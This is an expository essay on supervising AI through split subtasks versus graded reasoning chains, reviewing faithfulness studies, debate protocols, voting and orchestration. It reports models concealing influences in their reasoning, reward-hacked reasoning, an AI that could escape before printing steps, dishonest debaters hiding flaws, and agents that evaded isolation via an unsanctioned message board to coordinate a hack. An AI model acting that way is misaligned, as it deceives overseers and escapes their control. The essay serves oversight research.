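The two practices also share the same goals. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more in mathematics than in fields where bad behaviour can improve the measured result. When good written reasoning, good subtasks and good answers tend to occur together, an experiment can't easily show which of them the supervisor needed to check.

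The trial report is a better test. If a model writes "the report mentions no earlier withdrawals", a grader has to read all thirty pages to check that one line. If the next line is "the table looks more reliable than the abstract", the grader has to make a judgement, and there may be no agreed answer to compare it with. A line like "I should look at the flow diagram next" may be sensible, but it is neither true nor false.

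To turn the line about withdrawals into a subtask, the developer has to write a question, such as "Who left the trial before the first dose, and on which page does the report say so?", and decide which pages the call reads and what form the answer takes. A supervisor can then check the page the call cites. If the call returns nobody, the supervisor still can't confirm that from a single page, but they know which question the call answered and which pages it had. A single chain lacks this structure unless the model happens to write its reasoning that way, so results on arithmetic are weak evidence of how much this design work helps. OpenAI said it didn't know how far its results would generalize beyond mathematics.

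### What goes wrong when the senses merge

It is a mistake to credit splitting with gains that came from grading lines of reasoning. *AGISF Week 4* describes Ought's argument and then OpenAI's mathematics result, including OpenAI's claim that the safer method also improved performance. Its conclusion covers chain of thought, least-to-most prompting and process supervision together, and suggests that safety "could, in fact, be cheap". But OpenAI's result came from using step scores to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems that had not been divided among calls. The gain on SCAN is no better as evidence, because least-to-most prompting, as *AGISF Week 4* describes it, involves no training or grading. Reppert and colleagues did measure the effect of splitting, and two of their extra calls made the answers about adherence less accurate.

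CeSIA draws a similar inference more cautiously, suggesting that process supervision "might similarly" help with long-term planning and decision making, based on the mathematics results. But OpenAI's annotators could see the correct answers to the mathematics problems, and nobody has correct answers for long-term plans.

The opposite mistake is to treat the dangers of grading written reasoning as dangers of splitting a task. Baker and colleagues presented their result as a complication for Ought's "safety by construction". But Ought was writing about systems made of parts that people understand, whereas Baker and colleagues studied a model that did the whole task itself. Their warning applies to a split task mainly when the models doing the subtasks are also trained on ratings.

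Korbak and colleagues list process supervision, meaning supervision of the written reasoning, among the things that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Here too, a reader who takes the phrase in Ought's sense could easily mistake this for a claim that dividing a literature review among model calls makes a model hide its thinking.

They also say that process supervision could make it possible to supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. Ought's main argument is similar, but grading the lines of a long chain of reasoning has this advantage only if a person can judge each line, and the trial report example shows how easily that condition fails.

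### Questions that separate the senses

A reader can usually work out which practice an author means by asking:

1. What does the supervisor look at when giving a grade? It may be a list of subtasks and their results, the lines one model wrote before its answer, or a proposed action that nobody has carried out yet.
2. What does the next part of the work receive? If it gets only what the developer passes on, the task is split in the sense Ought cares about. If it gets everything written so far, the author is describing a chain, even if the author calls the lines subtasks.
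3. What happens to the grade? The developer may use it to change the program, to choose among finished answers, or to train the model. The evidence that models learn to hide things comes from the last of these.
4. Can a good final result raise the score of an earlier part? If so, the feedback is at least partly outcome supervision, whatever the author calls it.

*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, an undated research project, shows why the first question is not enough. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to break a hard task into subtasks that a weaker model can do and a person can judge. The subtasks resemble those in Ought's practice, but the training also rewards the splitting model when the recombined answer is correct, so the choice of subtasks is under outcome supervision. The model could learn to choose subtasks that lead to high scores for reasons a person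 reading the list wouldn't recognise.

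## Does the answer depend on the steps the supervisor sees?

Checking a step is useful only if the answer depends on that step. A supervisor may confirm that 18 people left the pill group, but that is no reason to trust the answer if the model got it some other way. Whether splitting the task solves this problem depends on what the last call receives.

### What the last call receives

Let x be everything the user supplies (in the dropout example, the question and the trial report), r the visible text that a supervisor can check, and a the answer. An arrow points from the model's inputs to what it writes, so "a ← x, r" means that the model writes the answer with both x and r available.

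| Arrangement | Where the visible text comes from | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | r ← x | a ← x, r |
| Split, question in view | r₁ ← x₁ and r₂ ← x₂ | a ← x, r₁, r₂ |
| Split, results only | r₁ ← x₁ and r₂ ← x₂ | a ← i, r₁, r₂ |

Here x₁ is the trial report with the question about group sizes, and x₂ is the report with the question about dropouts. The i in the last row is the instruction for the computation call, which includes the formula for a completion rate. The developer wrote this instruction in advance, and it is the same for every trial.

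*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a single chain in the same way. The model generates its reasoning from the input, then generates its answer from both the input and the reasoning. It can therefore still use the trial report when it writes its last line. The model may have reached 5 points before writing any lines, or it may have looked up the 18 again without using line 2.

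A split that keeps the original question visible has the same weakness, since the recomposition call can read the report too. Developers have a good reason to build splits this way, because a call that sees the question can notice when a result doesn't fit it.

Only the results-only split closes this route. In terms of probability,

P(a | x, r₁, r₂) = P(a | i, r₁, r₂)

Once the results are fixed, changing the trial report can't change the answer. This particular trial can affect the answer only through the numbers 120, 120, 18 and 12. Reppert and colleagues call this property causality in their taxonomy.

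The equation doesn't guarantee that the computation call uses the numbers well. A broken call that returned 5 for every trial would satisfy it. If the trial is famous, the call might also match the four numbers to the published result, which the model learned in training. For a general-knowledge question there may be no document to withhold, because every call can draw on the same training.

The results can also carry more information than the supervisor notices. Four whole numbers below 1,000 can hold at most about 40 bits, roughly as much as five letters of plain text. A paragraph of prose can hold far more, including a choice of emphasis that steers the last call. The subquestions can also carry unnoticed information if a model writes them after reading the report. For example, "Which page confirms that 18 people left the pill group?" already contains the answer.

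### Changing 18 to 30

A developer can test whether the answer depends on the visible text by changing the text. In the single chain, the developer stops the model after line 2, replaces the 18 dropouts with 30, corrects the subtraction to 120 − 30 = 90, and lets the model continue. If the answer depends on that line, the pill's completion rate must fall to 75% while the placebo's stays at 90%, widening the gap from 5 points to 15.

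If the single chain still ends in 5, the model did not rely on the edited line. This may be good for accuracy. The model may have reread the report and written "the report gives 18, so I will correct this". A reader of the whole chain would see the correction, but a program that compares only the answers before and after the edit would conclude that the model ignored its written reasoning. A split with the question in view can produce the same ambiguous result, since the last call can also compare the 30 with the report.

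In the results-only split, the computation call has nothing to compare the 30 with. If it returns anything other than 15, it has ignored its input or made an arithmetic mistake.

The developer has to choose an edit that would change the answer. Changing 18 to 6 would raise the pill group's completion rate to 95%, but the gap to the placebo group would still be 5 points, so the answer would be the same whether or not the model used the edited number.

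### A direct comparison

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared chains of reasoning with split questions on one Anthropic model, which had the same base as Claude 1.3. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets suit step-by-step reasoning, one covers elementary science, and one contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

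They prompted the model in three ways:

- *Chain of thought*: the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- *Chain-of-thought decomposition*: the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another, all in one context, so it can see the original question and everything it has written so far.
- *Factored decomposition*: the model writes subquestions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question. The model fills the answers into the remaining subquestions, revises the list, and continues until it has what it needs. A recomposition call then chooses the final answer.

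In one of their worked examples, the question is the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time top scorer. In the factored version, one call names LeBron James as the top scorer, another is asked only who LeBron James's wife is, and a third is asked only for Savannah James's maiden name.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran four tests of faithfulness. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave the answer it reached with the full reasoning. The score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach that answer. In the mistake test, they had the model itself put an error into one step and continue reasoning from there, then counted how often the final answer changed.

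The other two tests introduced a bias. In one, the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". The researchers never saw the model mention either bias in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy means something outside the written reasoning affected the answers.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
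|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example answer is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Without reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly with worked examples and 72.8% with none. Factored decomposition improved on the worked examples alone by only about a third as much as chain of thought did. It did best on every test of faithfulness, but the "always A" test showed no clear difference between the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute factored decomposition's 2.1-point gain there to noise.

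### What the comparison leaves unsettled

The tests give conflicting results for decomposition in one context. Its answers changed three times as often as those of ordinary chain of thought when the reasoning contained a mistake, which suggests that the model relied more on what it had written. But it lost more accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the scaled scores and ranked it as more faithful than chain of thought, but they made no claim about which tests matter most. Someone mainly worried about pressure from users would reverse the ranking.

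Splitting seems to have had two separate effects. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers raised the rate on the mistake test from 9.6% to 28.7%, and moving the subquestions into separate calls added only another 4.9 points. Separation made much more difference when the user suggested a wrong answer, because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't see the suggestion unless a subquestion repeated it.

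In this study's factored decomposition, the recomposition prompt included the original question and the answer choices. It also described the subquestion answers as "definitely correct" and instructed the model to defer to them entirely, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt asked only for the most likely answer given the reasoning. Some of the extra reliance on the visible results may therefore come from this instruction, and the study has no comparison that would separate its effect from that of the decomposition itself.

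Even with the instruction, the last call often kept its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the final answer. If this holds for factored decomposition, the 33.6% in the table means that the answer changed in at most about half of the cases where it should have. Mistakes had the least effect on the elementary science questions, which the model also answered best without reasoning, so it probably knew many of the answers already.

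One published sample shows that the final answer can be only loosely tied to the results. The question is when to watch out for vampires, and the correct choice is that there is no need, because vampires aren't real. The results of the separate calls were that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the best time to watch out for them is a new moon. The recomposition call chose "in dark places", which was not in any of the results.

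The researchers also checked how often the model agreed with a user who first introduced themselves as holding a certain view. A model that ignored the view should disagree about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases when using factored decomposition and 4.7% when using chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as greater faithfulness. The model reasoned openly about the user's views, so the bias was not hidden, and it probably agreed less when using factored decomposition because the subquestions left out who the user was.

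This is one study of one model from 2023, and it didn't include the results-only split. Its questions would need some rewriting for that split. For example, the last call could receive only "Group 1: 1996. Group 2: 2004. Which is earlier?" instead of a question about whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. It would then have no band names to prompt its memory.

### How often models state what influenced them

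Later studies mostly look at single chains from models trained to reason at length. A common method is to put a hint into a multiple-choice question, find the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

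Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low rates for the two models in Anthropic's study don't describe reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

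Planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests on standard benchmarks without them. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

Mentioning the hint is also a weak form of disclosure, because a model can note the user's preference without writing that it will adjust its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, therefore looked for a stated decision to follow the preference. They gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's outlook. They compared only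 cases where the same model had taken no firm position without that information.

The models got the same information, in identical wording, either in the user's message or from a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the user's message and the tool.

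This may matter for split tasks, because a model that hands out subtasks usually gets the results back through tool calls. If the finding carries over, the organising model's reasoning would be least informative about the material the supervisor has checked. But Gema and colleagues tested user preferences rather than subtask results, and they note that their measure covers what the reasoning reports, not whether it caused the answer.

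### Omitting an influence and ignoring the text

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't describe everything inside a large network, so an omission may mean only that the account is incomplete. They tested three small models with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion on the answer. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful in every setting.

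They then replaced the reasoning that had failed this standard with three dots. If the model no longer gave the hinted answer, the reasoning must have contributed to that answer without mentioning the hint. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

The researchers also gave the models several attempts at each question. With 16 attempts, one model almost always produced at least one explanation that mentioned the professor. More attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. Chance or limited space therefore explains only some of the cases where a model doesn't mention a hint.

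A hint test checks whether the reasoning discloses an influence, while changing 18 to 30 checks whether the answer follows the written numbers. A chain can pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a colleague of the user says they expect a gap of about 5 points, and a single chain then gives 5 without mentioning the remark. The remark may have made the model settle on one of two possible dropout figures, with the rest of the calculation following from it. In a results-only split, the remark doesn't reach the computation call, so it can influence the answer only through an earlier call.

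Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways reasoning can be unfaithful and a different kind of test for each. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification, which tests with hints can expose. It may need the text as space for computation that the words don't describe, which editing or removing the text can reveal. Or it may carry information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text should make the model perform worse. No single test finds all three, and Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports a full set.

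### The unseen process behind each step

Even if the answer depends entirely on the results that the supervisor checked, Byrnes's objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* still applies. Each result, like each printed item in his laser sensor example, comes from thinking that nobody saw. For this reason he calls the name "process-based" almost a "shell game".

He separates what developers plan to do from their hope that the printed items describe everything relevant that is going on. An AI could work out how to get onto the internet before printing its first item, and then print whatever would help it escape.

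The same essay gives a more ordinary example that is harder to dismiss. The AI proposes spending $225 on an official laser safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. An auditor can judge whether the purchase is sensible, but can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. It may already know how to calculate the limit and have written this because auditors tend to approve of such reasons.

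In the notation above, r₂ ← x₂ leaves out the unseen computation that the dropout call uses to turn x₂ into r₂. A results-only split makes the answer depend on r₂, but it doesn't show what produced r₂.

This hardly matters for the dropout call, because anyone with the trial report can confirm the 18 and the 12, however the model found them. It matters more for a result like "the risk of bias in this study is acceptable". A supervisor who can't easily check that judgement would want to know what the model based it on, and the printed sentence may not show that.

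One reply is to keep each call too small for a hidden plan. Byrnes accepts that a single pass through GPT-4 before the next piece of text is less worrying than an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the web, but he can't say how small a call must be before he would stop worrying. He also doubts that an AI with so little room to think could do much useful work. His doubts assume that advanced AI will learn more like a human brain than a language model, and he says they may not apply to language models.

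Ought answers the doubt about usefulness by arguing that many small calls can together do what one large call does. But keeping the calls small has become harder. The model Reppert and colleagues used had little room for long reasoning. Today a developer can give a subtask such as the dropout count to a model that writes pages of reasoning before it returns two numbers. The supervisor then has a single chain of reasoning inside that call, and reading it raises the same questions as reading any other chain.

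Capping the length of the written reasoning doesn't solve this either, because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, says that the set of tasks the model can do with no written reasoning "is greatly expanded". A developer who uses such a model through a commercial service cannot directly measure how much computation happens inside a call. Davies and Bearman recommend that AI companies give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, so that they can check whether the model still needs to write its reasoning down for complex tasks.

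A developer can still use a small model without long reasoning for simple subtasks, such as finding two numbers in a report. The problem is hard subtasks, such as judging the quality of a study, where a stronger model helps most and the supervisor is least able to check the result.

Separation still has some value when a call reasons at length, because it limits what the call can reason about. A dropout call that receives only the report and its own question doesn't know that the user hopes for a small gap, so it can't adjust its count to please them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found evidence for this benefit when they measured a smaller loss of accuracy with separation after a user suggested a wrong answer, although their model did not reason at such length.

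### Keeping the calls apart

All of this assumes that each call receives only what the developer passes to it. Ordinary code can guarantee this for a call that takes in text and returns text. The guarantee is weaker when the call runs an agent, meaning a model that can run commands, open files or use the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where separation failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

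The same kind of leak would defeat supervision that checks only the results of a split task, although these agents weren't parts of a split task and no supervisor was combining their results into one answer. If the dropout call and the computation call could both write to a shared folder, the answer would come from i, r₁, r₂ and the folder's contents, but the supervisor would have checked only r₁ and r₂. A stored memory or a log file that several calls can read would have the same effect.

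A developer can test for such leaks by putting an invented detail, such as a patient number, into the input of one call and searching the inputs and outputs of the other calls for it. If the detail turns up in a call that should not have received it, the calls are not separate, even if the program's diagram shows them that way.

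## Do correct parts make a correct whole, and what does splitting cost?

Even if the calls stay separate and the answer comes only from results that a supervisor can check, the answer can still be wrong. A small chance of error in each subtask becomes a large chance of error over many subtasks, and every subtask can succeed without the results answering the question.

### How small errors add up

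Suppose a program makes 100 calls, each right 99% of the time, and its answer is right only if every call is. If the errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The program fails in almost two runs out of three, although nearly every call a developer inspects will look fine.

Repeating the work helps a great deal. If three calls attempt each subtask and the program takes the majority answer, a subtask fails only when at least two of the three calls are wrong. The chance of that is

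3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and 0.9997^100 is about 97%. So three times as many calls turn a 37% chance of success into 97%.

This calculation assumes that the three tries go wrong independently. Suppose a fifth of the errors come from the input, such as an ambiguous sentence in a trial report that misleads all three tries in the same way. The program then succeeds about 80% of the time. If all the errors come from the input, success stays at 37% despite the extra calls. On a hard subtask, voting can lower accuracy. When a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

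Voting can't repair a bad split either. In the dropout example, if no call counts the people who left before their first dose, voting over three tries at each call will still give a gap of 5 points, because voting only compares answers to the questions that were asked.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on a far larger scale. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

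Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate call. The call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results, which the program passes to the next call. MAKER keeps asking for new tries until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a try is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong tries agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

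1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. At that rate, the full run would succeed only about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises the success rate to about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks stay practical.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such replies were often a sign that the model had become confused, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two tries were both wrong. With these rules and a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, made every move correctly. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models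 that wrote out the whole solution in one call did well up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed almost every time beyond that.

Small subtasks are essential to this result. If one call has to make many moves, a vote counts only when the whole sequence matches another one, and long sequences seldom do. By the paper's formula, if each move is right 99% of the time and the voting lead is the same, calls of 100 moves cost about 2.7 times as much overall as calls of one move, and calls of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much.

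The puzzle is unusually well suited to splitting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the split and the strategy because they were testing whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one. Each move has one right answer under that strategy, so a program can count votes by exact match. The only history a call needs is the position of the disks and the previous move. A thirty-page trial report has none of these features. Someone has to decide which questions to ask, two good answers may be worded differently, and the important detail may be in a section that the call never receives.

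Meyerson and colleagues list finding good ways to split a problem as an open problem. In early experiments, a version of MAKER in which model calls also proposed and voted on splits gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. They also ask, without answering, whether there are important problems that cannot be split finely enough.

### Knowing the parts without the whole

Models can also fail at a question after answering all its parts correctly. Press and colleagues named this the "compositionality gap" in 2022, when they tested the GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts. According to Reppert and colleagues, when the models answered every subquestion correctly, they still got the full question wrong around 40% of the time.

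The gap is smaller in newer models but hasn't closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested pairs of operations such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a birth year. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but give the wrong year when asked directly about the book. The gap on four such tasks was:

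| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 72% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

These figures are a reason not to trust a model with an undivided task just because it did well on each kind of subtask. They aren't evidence against splitting, because in the tests the call that answers the full question doesn't receive the answers to the subquestions. Press and colleagues found that written reasoning narrowed the gap and that having the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions narrowed it further.

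### Judges who see one piece of an argument

The parts of most real tasks require more judgement than a birth year does. Ought (2020) tested what happens when several people each judge one part. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review, and each judged one piece of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotes, or the main claim with its subclaims. Ought accepted a claim only if every piece of its argument passed.

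Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the best setting classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose this setting after seeing the results, and others did worse. At a plainer setting, which Ought used to study the mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, classifying 28 of the 49 correctly.

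For eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The judges did not have the review to check, and the second expert could reply only with quotes, none of which showed that the connection was missing.

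In another case the pieces were accurate but misleading out of context. The claim was that a film's activists were in high school, and in the quotes the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the experts couldn't fit it into a short quote.

This was a small, exploratory study, and the judges often disagreed about the same piece. Ought thought that smaller pieces and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but hadn't tried either. A larger argument would also have to handle true claims with indirect support. One review showed that a film was good with a paragraph describing its scenes, but no single sentence in it was strong evidence.

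### A flaw that nobody can locate

Ought's judges missed flaws that a reader of the full review could have found. In some arguments, even an expert who knows there is a flaw can't find it. Researchers found this problem while working on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. One system defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, its opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for a human judge. For example, an argument about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library is installed.

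In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could win a debate by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are hard to check. Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range from 2 to its square root into two halves, and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. If the dishonest debater divides the range into 100 parts, 99 of the claims are true, and a supervisor who checks five at random will find the false one only 5% of the time.

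A split task can have this problem even without debaters. If training rewards a model for splitting tasks into parts that pass inspection, the model can score well with a split that has one bad part that is hard to find.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the factoring case, the estimator can give the subclaim about each half a probability of 50%. The prover can't show that either estimate is wrong without knowing where the factor is, and two subclaims at 50% don't support the conclusion, so the estimator wins.

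Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can win on average against false claims. But an honest prover with a true claim is sure to win only if it can find a split in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no such split. A July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined this stability condition wrongly.

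*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an October 2026 follow-up by Li, Xun and colleagues, shows what stability means for a supervisor. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If a system counts two-thirds of them as sound and supportive when there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers it counts must be wrong. Checking ten of those at random would expose an error about 94% of the time. If the system counts exactly 50, a single bad paper overturns the result, so the supervisor would have to check all 50. Under the proposed protocol, a system that relies on such a fragile argument loses the debate.

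Their proofs also show that the guaranteed chance of finding a false subclaim falls as the splitting gets deeper. In the two-thirds case, each check has at least a one in four chance of finding one. If the system supports each subclaim with a similar split, and each of the resulting subclaims with another, the guaranteed chance per attempt falls to one in 64. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people for their verdicts. Neither paper tests its protocol on real models.

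By this standard, a chain of 100 subtasks that must all be right is the most fragile kind of argument. MAKER's million moves also form such a chain, but each move is trivial to check. A supervisor of a policy forecast would want fewer subtasks that all have to be right and more independent lines of evidence.

### When every written line is correct

Written steps can mislead in a similar way, except in strict deduction. If a problem statement is complete and each line follows from the problem and the earlier lines, the last line is correct too. This is one reason step grading works well in mathematics.

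Outside mathematics, a chain can mislead through what it leaves out. Suppose the trial report lists ten side effects, two of which were more common among people who took the pill. A model truthfully writes that each of the other eight was no more common with the pill than with the placebo, and ends by summarizing those eight findings. Every line is true, so a grader who checks each one against the report would pass them all. But a reader would probably conclude that the pill has no side effects. To catch this, the grader has to check what the whole chain leaves out, which Ought's judges failed to do.

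Uncertainty also accumulates across lines. If each of ten lines is 90% likely to be right given the lines before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A grader who passes every line that is probably right would pass this chain, even though it probably contains an error. Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions by multiplying the line probabilities, which would give this chain a score of about 0.35.

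### The pull of end-to-end training

Even a good split may not stay as its designer intended. In its 2022 essay, Ought describes outcome supervision as an attractor, a state that systems tend to slide into. A developer starts with a split in which each part has a clear job. Adjusting all the parts together almost always improves the whole system's measured performance, but it "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret them separately.

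In the dropout example, suppose a developer trains the dropout call and the computation call together and rewards them for the right gap between the groups. If the dropout call returned 6 and 0 instead of 18 and 12, the completion rates would be 95% and 100%, but the gap would still be 5 points and the reward would be the same. The training therefore wouldn't ensure that the dropout call keeps counting dropouts.

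Ought notes that computer vision and language processing began with more structured systems and moved to end-to-end training because it worked much better. Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Ought suggests that process supervision could also sustain itself if one part of a system proposed changes with reasons and another rejected any change that left a part without a clear role. Ought concedes that this is a much weaker pull, because it protects only one system at a time and needs a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

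The argument is a forecast, though part of it is close to a matter of logic, since removing the requirement that each part do its own job can't lower the best score the system could reach. Whether training finds a better score with the available data and computing power is an empirical question. Ought thinks it would be enough for most systems to be largely process-based, with a little outcome training, by the time AI becomes powerful enough to transform society.

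### Lead models that learn to hand out subtasks

The obvious place to look for this pull is systems where a lead model, or orchestrator, learns to write subtasks, send them to other models and combine the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, names Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot as the best-documented commercial example. Moonshot trained the lead model with reinforcement learning, and reports that it can direct up to 100 other models and 1,500 coordinated tool calls. According to the survey, the training includes a measure that penalises parallel work that only pads out the record, but Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training.

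Research papers are more specific about what they reward. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the lead model and leaves the models that do the subtasks unchanged. *COLLATOR* (2026) first teaches the lead model to write plans that a program can run and then uses reinforcement learning. *AOrchestra* (2026) trains the lead model to copy an expert's decisions about what to delegate.

| System | What training rewards | How it judges the split |
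|---|---|---|
| *E³-Orch* | Task performance, low cost and "completeness" | The plan is well formed and can run |
| *COLLATOR* | Task success, low token use and low structural cost | A penalty for invalid plans |
| *AOrchestra* | Matching the expert's decisions | By its similarity to the expert's split |

The word "completeness" in *E³-Orch* could mislead readers. The three-call plan for the dropout question would score well on this measure because it is well formed and runs without trouble, even though it lacks the question about early withdrawals. Such a plan loses reward only if the final answer is wrong and the training data include the correct answer.

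These systems often beat a single model, but they use more tokens, partly because they read the same text repeatedly. If the thirty-page trial report has about 20,000 tokens, a single call reads it once. The group-size and dropout calls each read it once, for a total of 40,000 tokens, and running each call three times for a majority vote raises that to 120,000.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) measures the tradeoff across eight benchmarks. Its trained system scored 51.5 on average and used about 14,600 tokens per task. The best single model scored 39.2 with about 1,900 tokens. When that model could revise its answer three times, it used about 14,100 tokens and scored 42.4. The trained system therefore kept most of its advantage at similar token use, although the single model got no feedback on its revisions, and revising may not have been the best use of the extra tokens.

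A majority vote is a stronger baseline. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), the strongest single model with majority voting averaged 66.9 on a range of benchmarks, and the trained lead model averaged 70.5. The lead model averaged only 63.4 after supervised training, below the vote, and reinforcement learning added about seven points. The paper attributes some of the benefit of running calls in parallel to cross-checking between them, which is closer to voting than to dividing the work. Running more models in parallel doesn't reliably save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most models at once, but Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time.

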